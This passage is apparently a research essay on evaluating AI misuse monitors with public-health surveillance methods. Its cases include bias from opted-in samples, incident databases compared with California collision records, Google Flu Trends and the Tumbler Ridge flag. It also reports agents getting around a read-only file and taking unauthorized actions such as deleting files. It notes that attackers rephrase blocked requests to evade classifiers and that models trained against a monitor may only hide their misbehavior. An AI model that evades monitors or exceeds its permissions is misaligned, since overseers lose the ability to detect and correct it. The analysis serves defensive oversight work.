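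An AI company that monitors too little misses misuse among its existing customers, but if it demands too much access, some of them may move to open-weight models, where it can't monitor them at all. Monitoring each customer more could therefore reduce the share of all AI use that anybody monitors.

### Why an opted-in sample can mislead

Privacy rules can also limit the evidence. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval used only flagged sessions, and only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. Both restrictions can distort the measured rate of harm.

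For example, imagine 50,000 sessions, of which 10,000 come from accounts that opted in. Serious harm occurs in 1% of the opted-in sessions (100) and 3% of the others (1,200), so the overall rate is 2.6%. The monitor flags 200 of the opted-in sessions, and 60 of those contain serious harm.

| Sessions examined | Share with serious harm |
|---|---|
| All sessions | 2.6% |
| All opted-in sessions | 1% |
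| Flagged, opted-in sessions | 30% |

Reading more opted-in sessions would only make the estimate for the 1% more precise. People who share their data may be hobbyists with little confidential material, while banks and hospitals opt out. Agents at banks and hospitals do different work from hobbyists' agents and can cause different kinds of harm.

It was reasonable for Anthropic to respect its users' choices, and the restricted sample can still reveal types of harm worth fixing. But the published rates don't estimate how often either kind of session goes wrong in general. Users also choose which mode to work in. If they approve commands manually when the work is risky, manual sessions would contain more harm even if both checks were equally good.

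### News reports and California's collision records

Public incident databases avoid some of these privacy problems because they rely mainly on news reports, but journalists don't choose stories at random. Abraham and colleagues could measure the effect of this selection for autonomous vehicles because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision.

They compared the AI Incident Database with the state's records from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded zero to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. Shifting the database's counts by two months, to allow for late news coverage, raised the correlation to 0.20. No shift of up to six months produced a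 statistically significant correlation.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated," based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. The phases based on the two sources matched in 15.3% of months. Chance would produce 9.7% agreement, so Cohen's kappa was 0.06, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

Much of this disagreement came from the 54% of months in which the database had no incidents. Those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase the state's records never fell into, so they could not match. Abraham and colleagues count 85 months, although their dates span only 74. On their count, 46 months had no incidents in the database, and the two sources agreed in 13 of the other 39. Chance would produce about eight matches, so the news reports contained only a little information.

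In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions then fell to nearly zero in the state's records, but the incident database showed a small rise, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. Someone who relied on the database could have concluded that the roads were getting more dangerous after Cruise had taken its cars off them.

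The two sources do not cover exactly the same events, because the database includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervisor. With so few incidents a month, chance would also weaken the correlation even if journalists picked collisions at random. These problems probably explain part of the poor match, but they also apply to most other uses of the database, and few types of AI incident have mandatory records to check against.

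News reports are still useful for detail. Abraham and colleagues used them to identify Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its suspension in 2023 as turning points in California. This took some knowledge of the industry, because they could not tell from the counts alone what had changed.

### Why counts need a denominator

Even a complete count would not show whether AI systems were becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that incident counts combine three things: how much people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how likely people are to report the harm. In symbols:

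recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share reported

Exposure is the amount of use over which cases could occur. If recorded incidents double from 100 to 200, any of the three could be responsible:

| | Sessions | Harms per million sessions | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| More use | 20 million | 100 | 10% | 200 |
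| More harm per use | 10 million | 200 | 10% | 200 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 100 | 20% | 200 |

Only the third row means the system became more dangerous. An incident database cannot distinguish it from the other two.

California also requires companies to report how far their test vehicles drive. From December 2020 to November 2024 the vehicles drove 23.4 million miles autonomously, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents was roughly flat over this period, while incidents per mile tended to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, not greater danger, explains the number of incidents. But the evidence is weak, because the decline was not statistically significant and not all the incidents happened in California.

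Mengesha and colleagues applied the same idea to chatbots and self-harm. They estimated how many conversations US users had about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
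| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | Down by nearly half |

Total harm rose because use grew faster than the chatbots improved. Someone deciding how many crisis counselors to hire should look at the total, while someone judging whether chatbots became safer should look at the rate.

The estimates are rough. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied this and other OpenAI figures to every major chatbot. The rate of harmful responses came from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations, so the rate may be lower in ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per use had fallen, a 10% chance that both had risen, and a 32% chance that the data could not support a classification.

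A count from news reports would have been far worse. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But two of the 2025 entries summarized harm to large numbers of people, so an automated count of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

The denominator also has to match the activity the monitor covers. If a monitor reads 600,000 of a million sessions and finds 30 cases, the rate is 50 per million monitored sessions. Dividing by all million sessions gives 30 per million, as if the 400,000 unread sessions had contained no cases.

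Sometimes there is no good denominator. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of GitHub users who had starred eight popular tools. A star is only a bookmark, so it measures interest better than use. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks, because attackers don't disclose their use of AI and many failed attacks go unreported.

### Sentinel sites

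Closely watching a few places, which epidemiologists call sentinel sites, can reveal activity that ordinary reporting misses. In Guangdong, sentinel hospitals registered 166,729 cases of diarrhea and recorded how many patients gave samples and how many samples laboratories tested. The hospitals could not count people who stayed home, so the researchers also needed the household survey.

The US network FoodNet works on a larger scale. Its staff actively look for laboratory-diagnosed infections at ten sites that cover about 15% of the population. Scallan Walter and colleagues assumed that FoodNet recorded every confirmed *Salmonella* case in those areas, then used its rates to estimate the number nationwide.

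An AI company could recruit 20 or 30 organizations, including banks, hospitals and small software firms, to run every available monitor and have people check the results. It should include cloud providers and some customers with zero data retention. The main risk is that the organizations that volunteer will be the most careful ones. To see how serious this is, the company could invite organizations at random and record which ones refuse.

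### Random samples and surveys

A random sample can represent activity that a company does not normally observe, as long as it includes people outside the monitored group. Vermont's health department telephoned a probability sample of doctors every week. Each practice had a known chance of selection, so the department could use the results to estimate cases across all practices. But sampling unflagged sessions finds only what the monitor missed within traffic that the company already covers.

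For AI agents, a government agency or research group could survey a random sample of organizations, including those that run open-weight models themselves. If 12 of 400 reported a serious unauthorized action in the past year, the estimate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 5%. The true figure could be higher, because some organizations would not know about such an action or would refuse to answer.

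Surveys are better at finding victims than attackers. Criminals are unlikely to disclose how they use AI, but people can say whether somebody has tried to defraud them with a cloned voice. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys, along with data from AI providers, for harms that are too private for people to report.

### Active case-finding

Investigators can look for cases instead of waiting for reports. In Kentucky in 1983, a hepatitis A program that actively asked for reports found nine cases that the passive system would have missed. Health workers gave the patients' contacts preventive treatment, which averted an estimated seven more cases. German and colleagues put the direct cost at $4,299, or about $480 per extra case found.

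An AI company could similarly contact a group of its unmonitored customers every month and ask whether its models had deleted files, leaked passwords or taken other unauthorized actions. It could also offer to help these customers search their own logs, so that they keep their confidential records. For open-weight models, investigators would have to start from the harm, for example by asking fraud victims and police for evidence of AI use.

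Investigators should label the cases they find this way, so that anyone studying the trend can count them separately from ordinary reports.

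## Where the comparison with disease breaks down

Planted cases, random samples and most of the other methods borrowed from public health work for AI monitors with small changes. But AI misuse and misbehavior differ from disease in ways that can make the results misleading. The argument for borrowing the CDC framework has four premises:

1. Disease surveillance and AI monitoring both look for rare events through an imperfect filter.
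2. Both have limited capacity to respond to what they find.
3. Evaluators can measure the attributes for AI monitors.
4. Measuring them leads to better decisions.

The framework can also be useful for common events. In Lim and Neo's tests, agents got around a read-only file in most sessions, and a monitor for something that common would have a high predictive value positive (PVP). Whether the filter stays the same from month to month matters more than how rare the events are.

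### People and models adapt to the monitor

People who misuse AI can adapt to a monitor, whereas the measles virus does not change how it spreads when a health department starts counting cases. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can rephrase a blocked request until something works, then tell others how to get past the block.

Sensitivity to deliberate misuse can therefore fall even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of attack, and a classifier catches 95% of attempts for nine of them but only 20% for the tenth. Its overall sensitivity is 87.5%. If attackers discover this weakness and all switch to the tenth kind, its sensitivity drops to 20%.

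Adaptation also makes trends unreliable, because sensitivity no longer stays constant. If attempts double from 100 to 200 while new techniques cut sensitivity from 80% to 40%, the monitor records 80 cases both times.

Public health has some experience with evasion. Travelers can take medicine to hide a fever from airport screeners, and farmers may conceal sick animals if reporting them would mean losing the herd. A terrorist could choose an organism that BioWatch does not test for. Even bacteria can evolve to escape detection. In 2006, Swedish laboratories discovered a strain of chlamydia that some widely used tests missed because it lacked the piece of DNA those tests were designed to detect. People with this strain tested negative and often went untreated, which helped it spread.

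The chlamydia strain is probably a better comparison for AI agents than the terrorist. An agent that oversteps while trying to help has no particular reason to hide it. But if a developer trains a model to avoid a monitor's flags, the flags would disappear whether the training removed the bad behavior or only the signs that the monitor detects. The developer can check which happened by keeping a second monitor, or a separate set of tests, out of the training.

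For deliberate misuse, a company should report its classifier's average result, its result on the kind of attack it handles worst, and the date of the test. It should also report how long skilled testers needed to get past the classifier. The CDC framework has no attribute for this, but it may be the most informative figure when an opponent keeps trying. The UK's AI Security Institute often needed only hours to get past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards.

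### Copies of one model fail together

When hundreds of people eat the same contaminated food, epidemiologists call the result a common-source outbreak. A flaw in an AI model can have a similar effect because every copy of that version has it. Unlike people, who differ in their immunity, copies of a model differ only in their instructions, tools and surroundings, so a trick that works on one will probably work on many others.

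Evaluators can easily overestimate how much they have learned from a test for the same reason. Suppose a company tests its classifier on 1,000 attacks, but these are 50 variants of each of 20 basic techniques. If the classifier misses one variant, it will probably miss others like it. Epidemiologists who survey people in clusters, such as villages, correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

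effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *m* is the number in each cluster. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if results within a cluster are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 attacks give about as much information as 39 independent ones. If the classifier missed 10% of the 1,000, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 23%, instead of the 8% to 12% it would be if all the attacks were independent. Adding techniques would improve the estimate much more than adding variants.

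Shared failures can also limit the capacity to respond. An AI company can run more copies of a reviewing model far more easily than a health department can hire nurses. But a reviewer built on the same model as the monitor may repeat the monitor's mistakes, just as capture-recapture fails when two monitors share errors. The company also still needs people to decide whether to ban a customer or notify a regulator.

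If a faulty update caused 10,000 agents to misbehave and each triggered a flag within an hour, ten reviewers spending five minutes on each flag would need more than 83 hours to read them all. But they would only have to read enough to identify the cause. The company could then withdraw the update everywhere, much as officials recall a contaminated food. The average number of flags a day does not show whether a company can do this, so it should practice withdrawing an update and time how long it takes.

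It is also unclear how to count such failures. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across separate deployments. Epidemiologists avoid this choice by counting both outbreaks and cases, so the faulty update would be one outbreak with 10,000 cases.

### What a blocked action would have done

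Checking an agent's action before it runs prevents harm, but it also removes evidence of what harm the action would have caused. If auto mode stops an agent from deleting some files, nobody finds out whether the user would have missed them. A reviewer can still read the conversation and judge whether the user authorized the deletion, so the company can calculate PVP, but measuring how much harm the monitor prevented is much harder.

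Health departments also have to estimate how much harm they prevented. In the Kentucky hepatitis program, nobody could know which treated contacts would otherwise have fallen ill, so the figure of seven prevented cases was an estimate. AI companies can sometimes do better by running the blocked action on a copy of the user's files. Suppose a monitor blocks 400 deletions, and the company replays a random 100 of them. If 12 destroy data that has no backup, the company can estimate that 48 of the 400 would have done so, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 80.

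A replay would not show how a customer would have reacted to an email, or what the agent would have done next. With misuse, the company can't safely release the blocked answer to find out what happens. Somebody who was refused help with a pathogen may have given up, found the information elsewhere or never intended any harm. The company could let a small random share of flagged low-risk actions proceed and compare the results with those of the actions it blocked.

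Blocked actions also complicate comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies have the same amount of use:

| | Harmful actions attempted | Blocked | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Company B | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose Company A has half as many harmful incidents as Company B, but its agents attempt 50 times as many harmful actions. Company A would be far more dangerous if its monitor stopped working, but a count of completed harms would not reveal this. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's and the EU AI Act's definitions of an incident focus on harm that has occurred. Other high-risk industries systematically collect near misses, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. Companies should publish the number of blocked attempts alongside the number of completed harms.

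### Stability and flexibility

Measures of stability usually cover how often a system fails and how long repairs take. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes a month. If agents run a million commands a day and keep working during outages, about 30,000 commands a month go unchecked. If the agents have to wait, every command is checked, but each outage interrupts people's work. An evaluation should state whether agents keep working or wait during an outage.

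A monitor can also run normally without receiving the traffic it should check. Anthropic's biological classifier did not check traffic from a contractor feedback system for almost a year because of a wrong setting. A company could catch such problems by sending a known test message through every product each day and checking that the monitor flags it.

The CDC's 2001 guidelines suggest judging a surveillance system's flexibility by looking back at how it responded to a new demand. For an AI monitor, an evaluator could measure the time from the discovery of a new kind of harm until the monitor detects it with an agreed sensitivity. The CDC's example of flexibility is a national survey of health behavior that lets states add their own questions but keeps enough questions the same to allow comparisons. AI companies could similarly keep a core set of test cases and add new ones with each release.

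The two attributes can conflict because every change to a model or monitor may make earlier measurements invalid:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Sensitivity and false positive rate, since the model may write and act differently |
| New monitor or threshold | Both rates, with the old and new monitors checking the same events |
| New product or group of customers | Coverage, base rate and PVP |
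| New kind of harm | The case definition, then sensitivity to the new cases |
| New way to evade the monitor | Sensitivity to deliberate misuse |

For example, suppose a monitor detected 80 harmful actions by an old model and 40 by its replacement, over the same number of tasks. Very different changes could produce this result:

| | Harmful actions | Sensitivity | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 80% | 80 |
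| New model behaves better | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| New model is harder to monitor | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Some of both | 67 | 60% | 40 |

This is a practical problem, because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior. OpenAI cites this as evidence of better alignment, which its other alignment tests also support. But OpenAI can't tell from the flag counts alone how much of the drop came from better behavior. It would also need the monitor's sensitivity for each model, measured on the same kinds of behavior.

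A new kind of harm has a similar effect. If a monitor catches 90% of familiar cases but only 10% of a new kind, and the new kind makes up a fifth of all cases, the monitor's overall sensitivity is 74%. The published figure of 90% would still be correct for the cases in the original test, so the company could not detect the drop from the test results.

When a company replaces a monitor, it should run both versions on the same traffic for a few weeks. The overlap would show how much of any change in the number of flags came from the new monitor. Disease researchers compare detection methods in a similar way when they don't know exactly which outbreaks occurred. Watkins and colleagues consider this a particular strength of evaluations that only describe each method's alerts, because no method has to be treated as correct.

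### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a health monitor that performed well in development and badly in use. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google tested 50 million common search queries against past CDC figures and chose the 45 that matched best. The monitor's estimates were available a week or two before the official ones.

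Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the estimates with official data over ten flu seasons. They measured the match with R², the share of the week-to-week variation that one set of figures accounts for in the other:

| Model and area | R² while Google built the model | R² afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Original, United States | 0.91 | 0.64 |
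| Original, New York | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Updated, United States | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Updated, New York | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The original model's match in New York almost disappeared. Olson and colleagues had to compare statewide searches with emergency room visits in the city, but they did this for both periods, so this mismatch does not explain the drop. The updated model did better in New York after Google had finished building it, so a decline is not inevitable.

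The original model also missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. Its estimate of the extra illness that spring was 3% of the official figure. Yet R² for that wave was 0.91, because the estimates rose and fell at the right times and R² does not measure whether they are the right size.

Google then rebuilt the model using data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. The updated model's estimate for the spring wave was 94% of the official figure, but this was weak evidence of improvement because Google had used data from that wave to build the model. In the 2012–2013 season, the updated model estimated 2.7 times as much extra illness as the official data showed. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the model also placed the peak three weeks too late, and that Google recalibrated it again. According to *Social media*, an article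 about outbreak surveillance, Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

The errors have several possible explanations. News about flu can lead healthy people to search for it, and people with other illnesses may search for the same symptoms. Olson and colleagues suggest that search habits had changed and that later epidemics affected different age groups and places. Google had also changed its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which may have affected what people looked up.

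AI companies also have this last problem, because their own product generates the data. A new model may use different tools, phrase its reasoning differently or attract different customers. A company that retrains its monitor on missed cases should test the new version on cases that appeared later.

Health departments still had weekly reports of flu-like illness from doctors, so the errors eventually became obvious. Olson and colleagues concluded that searches were no substitute for these reports. An AI company needs a similar source of data that does not depend on the monitor, such as regular human review of a random sample.

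### Who does the evaluation

A health department does not profit from the disease it tracks, but an AI company usually sells the model, runs the monitor, decides what counts as a case and chooses which results to publish. The figures can be too favorable even if everybody is honest, because employees tend to write test cases for problems they have already thought of, which are also the problems they designed the monitor to catch.

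Sidhu and colleagues find that regulations and standards usually make the organizations that develop or use AI mainly responsible for monitoring. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered production incidents in general, not specifically misuse, but it shows why a company should not evaluate a monitor using only its own records of what it detected.

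The health framework offers little help with evaluators' independence. *Surveillance systems evaluation* (Calba, Goutard and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 15 published approaches to evaluating surveillance and found that only five described who should carry out the evaluation. One required a team of three or four, led by someone with five years of experience in disease surveillance, while another required little specialist knowledge.

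Both insiders and outsiders evaluated Google Flu Trends. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), from Google and the CDC, compared the estimates with official figures and measured the size of the errors as well as the correlation. Olson and colleagues, from New York City's health department and other outside institutions, could later do their own analysis because they had access to both Google's estimates and the official data.

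Researchers rarely have comparable data for AI monitors. They can test a product with their own cases, as Ji and colleagues did with auto mode, but they can't see its ordinary traffic, so they can estimate sensitivity to certain kinds of cases but not the base rate or the PVP in everyday use. Independent results are not necessarily more representative, because outside testers choose their own mix of cases.

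The company could publish its case definition and standard of success in advance, and an outside evaluator could draw the random sample, label it and publish all four cells of the two-by-two table. The evaluator should also keep some test cases secret, as Apollo Research did when it tested Anthropic's classifier. The company would still control access to its data, but it would have less freedom to choose a flattering result.

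### Does evaluation lead to better decisions?

Public health researchers have criticized their field's evaluations for decades. *Evaluation of animal and public health surveillance systems* (Drewe, Hoinville and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 99 articles and found that 48 assessed only one or two attributes. Only 27 assessed at least five, which Drewe and colleagues considered the minimum for a complete evaluation. Many articles did not state what the surveillance system was for, so readers could not tell why the evaluators had chosen those attributes. Sensitivity and timeliness were often assessed, perhaps partly because they were easy to calculate.

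Evaluations of surveillance systems still tend to be narrow. Martella, Scolamacchia and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of surveillance systems in veterinary public health*, examined evaluations published since 2010 that covered 157 systems. Fewer than a third assessed six or more attributes, and only 38% used a formal framework, most often the CDC's 2001 guidelines. Martella and colleagues point out that a narrow evaluation can be appropriate if it answers a specific question. For example, an AI company that wants to know whether its monitor is too slow does not need to measure everything else first.

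A more serious problem is that evaluators often don't know what to do with the results. Calba and colleagues found that none of the 15 approaches provided a standard for interpreting the results. Six offered only general questions about the attributes, such as whether the response time was appropriate. *Understanding occupational safety and health surveillance* criticizes the CDC guidelines as too generic to suit different types of system. The problem is not a shortage of guidance, since 34 guidelines and frameworks had been published by 2021.

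Some evaluators use scores instead of measurements. With OASIS, a tool for animal health surveillance, they score 78 criteria using a detailed guide. Scores let evaluators assess things that are hard to count, such as how well an organization works, but an average can hide a fatal weakness. If all 78 criteria counted equally, a system with full marks on 77 of them and zero for responding to alerts would score 99%. However, Drewe and colleagues found that surveillance evaluations used quantitative methods far more often than qualitative ones. They recommended using both, because interviews can help explain why a number is low.

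These reviews describe how people evaluate surveillance, but not whether the evaluations improve it. Evidence that some of the surveillance itself works is also limited. Twenty years after Buehler and colleagues raised this problem with outbreak detection, *An indicator framework for the monitoring and evaluation of event-based surveillance systems* (2024) still described a gap in the evidence about the effectiveness of systems that look for outbreaks in news reports, communities and clinics.

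Evaluating disease surveillance has sometimes proved useful. Drewe and colleagues cite an evaluation of brucellosis surveillance in Britain that led to recommendations that allowed substantial savings. They also credit performance indicators with a pivotal role in the announcement that rinderpest, a deadly cattle disease, had been eradicated. The indicators tracked details such as how many sampled animals had test results. Vaccination played a large part in eliminating the disease, but officials needed good surveillance to show that it was gone.

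An AI company is more likely to learn something useful if it decides in advance what it will do with each result. For example, it could decide that if sensitivity to unauthorized deletions is below 80%, agents will need a person's approval to delete anything that isn't backed up. The right threshold depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms would do. If the company would release the same product whether sensitivity was 40% or 90%, measuring sensitivity might still inform customers but would not affect the release.

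### Alternatives to the disease framework

The simplest alternative is to rely on benchmark scores. A fixed set of test cases takes few resources to run and lets everyone compare monitors under the same conditions, which is especially useful to engineers checking whether a change helped. But a benchmark can't show how common real cases are, whether the monitor detects them or whether anyone responds to its flags. Evaluators who use the CDC framework also need benchmarks to estimate sensitivity, so the choice is whether to measure anything else as well.

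Computer security teams use measures such as the average time to detect an attack and the average time to respond. They also check which known techniques their defenses can detect, using public catalogs such as MITRE ATT&CK, and hire people to attack their systems. These methods suit deliberate misuse better than the disease framework does, because they are designed for an opponent who adapts. But the average detection time leaves out attacks that nobody detects, and having a rule for a technique does not mean the rule works. Many overeager actions involve no attacker and would not appear in a catalog of attacks.

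Drug safety monitoring is closer to the situation of an AI company in one respect, because the manufacturer profits from the product and has a legal duty to pass on reports of serious harm. Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of its reports. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Applied to AI, it might compare reports of deleted files for one model with those for all other models:

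| | Deleted files | Other problems | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = (30/200) / (50/1,000) = 15% / 5% = 3

Deleted files make up three times as large a share of the reports for Model X, which is a good reason to investigate, but it does not mean that Model X deletes files three times as often. Users may have reported more deletions after a news story, or Model X may cause fewer problems of other kinds. This method would be useful for public incident databases, which rarely have data on how much people use each model. It would be less useful to a company that can count its own sessions and calculate a rate directly.

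*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a different way to borrow from public health. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer long before they understood how smoke damages cells, and the paper suggests looking for similar statistical patterns in AI advice without understanding the model's internal workings. A judging model would record each exchange between an expert and an AI in eight standard fields, including what the expert asked, what the AI recommended and whether the expert overruled it. The judging model would also score how well the recommendation follows the organization's policies and how well the evidence supports it.

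Standard records could make it much easier to compare organizations. Tempest-Walters gives the example of cholesterol tests, which were too inconsistent for valid comparisons until a CDC program gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. In a small trial, the two scores differed for 51% of the AI outputs, so they seem to measure different things.

But the proposal is still a concept, and the trial mainly showed that the judge gave the same scores when it ran twice, which doesn't mean the scores were correct. Tempest-Walters leaves whether low scores predict actual harm to later research, and acknowledges that the judge is the same kind of system as the one it assesses. The proposal also requires written policies, a body of evidence and experts who review the advice. A hospital or bank may have all of these, but a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight probably does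 not. Even where such a judge is practical, an organization would have to measure its sensitivity and false positive rate before relying on its scores.

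## Usefulness and cost: a complete worked evaluation

A monitor can detect nearly every case and still prevent no harm if nobody acts on its flags. German and colleagues call a surveillance system useful if it contributes to preventing or controlling harmful events, and they give some credit for improving understanding of those events. Buehler and colleagues apply a stricter standard to outbreak detection, which must lead to an effective intervention to count as useful. The stricter standard suits AI monitors meant to prevent harm.

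*An indicator framework for the monitoring and evaluation of event-based surveillance systems* sorts measures into five levels, which also work for an AI monitor:

| Level | Example for an AI monitor |
|---|---|
| Input | Reviewers' hours and computing costs |
| Activity | Commands checked |
| Output | Flags raised or reports filed |
| Outcome | Accounts banned or files restored |
| Impact | Harm prevented |

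Outputs are much easier to measure than impact. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC from January to June 2026. OpenAI can't know how many children those reports helped protect unless the police tell it. Amazon filed far more reports in 2025 and retracted nearly all of them, so a large number of reports is not evidence that a monitor is useful.

Buehler and colleagues also recommend listing the outbreaks a health department detected and each method's role in detecting them. A monitor that flagged a deleted folder prevented very little if the user would have noticed the deletion within minutes anyway.

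### The flag before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection identified a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities," according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and stepbrother at home, six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

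The monitor succeeded if judged only on detection. About eight months before the attack, it flagged the attacker's account and a person reviewed the flag.

The attacker used a second ChatGPT account despite the ban, OpenAI's vice president of global policy disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. A company that counted every ban as harm prevented would have wrongly included this one.

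O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" when it reviewed the first account. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, so that it can refer a user who never mentions a target, a method and a time. It would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks of its automated thresholds.

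According to the letter, the experts worked on the criteria "several months ago," which suggests that at least some of that work came before the attack. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but reported no answer. The date matters because a company that loosens its criteria can apply the new ones to accounts it has already reviewed, much as epidemiologists count old cases again under a new definition.

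OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). British Columbia asserts in a lawsuit that a call could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*), but nobody knows whether it would have. That depends on what the police would have found in 2025 and what they could legally have done about it.

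The lawsuit also alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that company leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). If that is true, the staff judged correctly and the failure was the leaders' decision, so better training for reviewers would not have helped.

Outsiders can't settle this without the conversations and the review notes. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging the order (Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

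Judging OpenAI's old threshold by one terrible outcome would also be a mistake, because the company may have banned many people for similar conversations who never hurt anyone. An evaluator would need a sample of all the accounts that OpenAI reviewed and did not refer.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not report how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The number shows that OpenAI acts on some flags, but not how much violence this prevents. The company plans to publish a safety report in early 2027 but has not said which figures the report will contain.

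Referrals can also do harm. As evidence that they work, OpenAI linked to a news story about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. The authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the accusation is false, it led to the detention of an innocent man. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should be more open about their safety practices instead of reporting more users to the police.

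### Simplicity and cost

German and colleagues suggest judging how simple a system is by drawing a flow chart, then counting the organizations involved and measuring the time people spend on training, follow-up and maintenance. In the simplest design, the person who identifies a case also uses the information.

OpenAI's process for violent threats is more complex. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated detection, review by trained staff, a deeper investigation of serious cases and, if the risk is imminent and credible, a referral to the police. The police then decide what to do. If each of four steps passes on 90% of true cases, only 66% get through all four. But the extra steps protect people from mistaken referrals, so removing them could do more harm than good.

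Buehler and colleagues separate the fixed cost of running a system from the variable cost of responding to its alarms. For an AI monitor, the fixed cost includes engineering and the computing needed to read the traffic. The variable cost includes reviewers' time and the work that users lose when the monitor interrupts them. Users' losses do not appear in the company's accounts, but an evaluation from the community's standpoint has to include them.

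A program can also look cheaper per case found than per case prevented. Kentucky's hepatitis program spent about $480 for each extra case it found and about $614 for each of the estimated seven cases it prevented, not counting the cost of the preventive treatment.

### When a flag is worth opening

A reviewer should open a flag if the expected benefit is greater than the cost. Let *p* be the probability that the flag is a true case, *L* the loss that a review would avert if it is, and *c* the cost of the review:

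*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*

*L* is usually smaller than the total damage, because some of the damage may already be permanent and reviewers sometimes miss real cases. Suppose an unauthorized deletion costs a customer $500 on average, and a reviewer who opens the flag in time recognizes and reverses the deletion 90% of the time. *L* is then 90% of $500, or $450. If a review costs $15, the flag is worth opening when *p* is above 15/450, or about 3.3%.

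Reviewers can also reverse an action that the customer wanted. If they do this for 5% of the harmless flags they open, and each mistake costs the customer $60, the average cost per harmless flag (*w*) is $3. Including it raises the threshold slightly:

*p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*, or *p* > (*c* + *w*)/(*L* + *w*) = 18/453 = 4.0%

The threshold depends heavily on the possible harm. If a review could avert a $50,000 loss and the other costs stayed the same, a flag would be worth opening even if only one in 2,700 were real.

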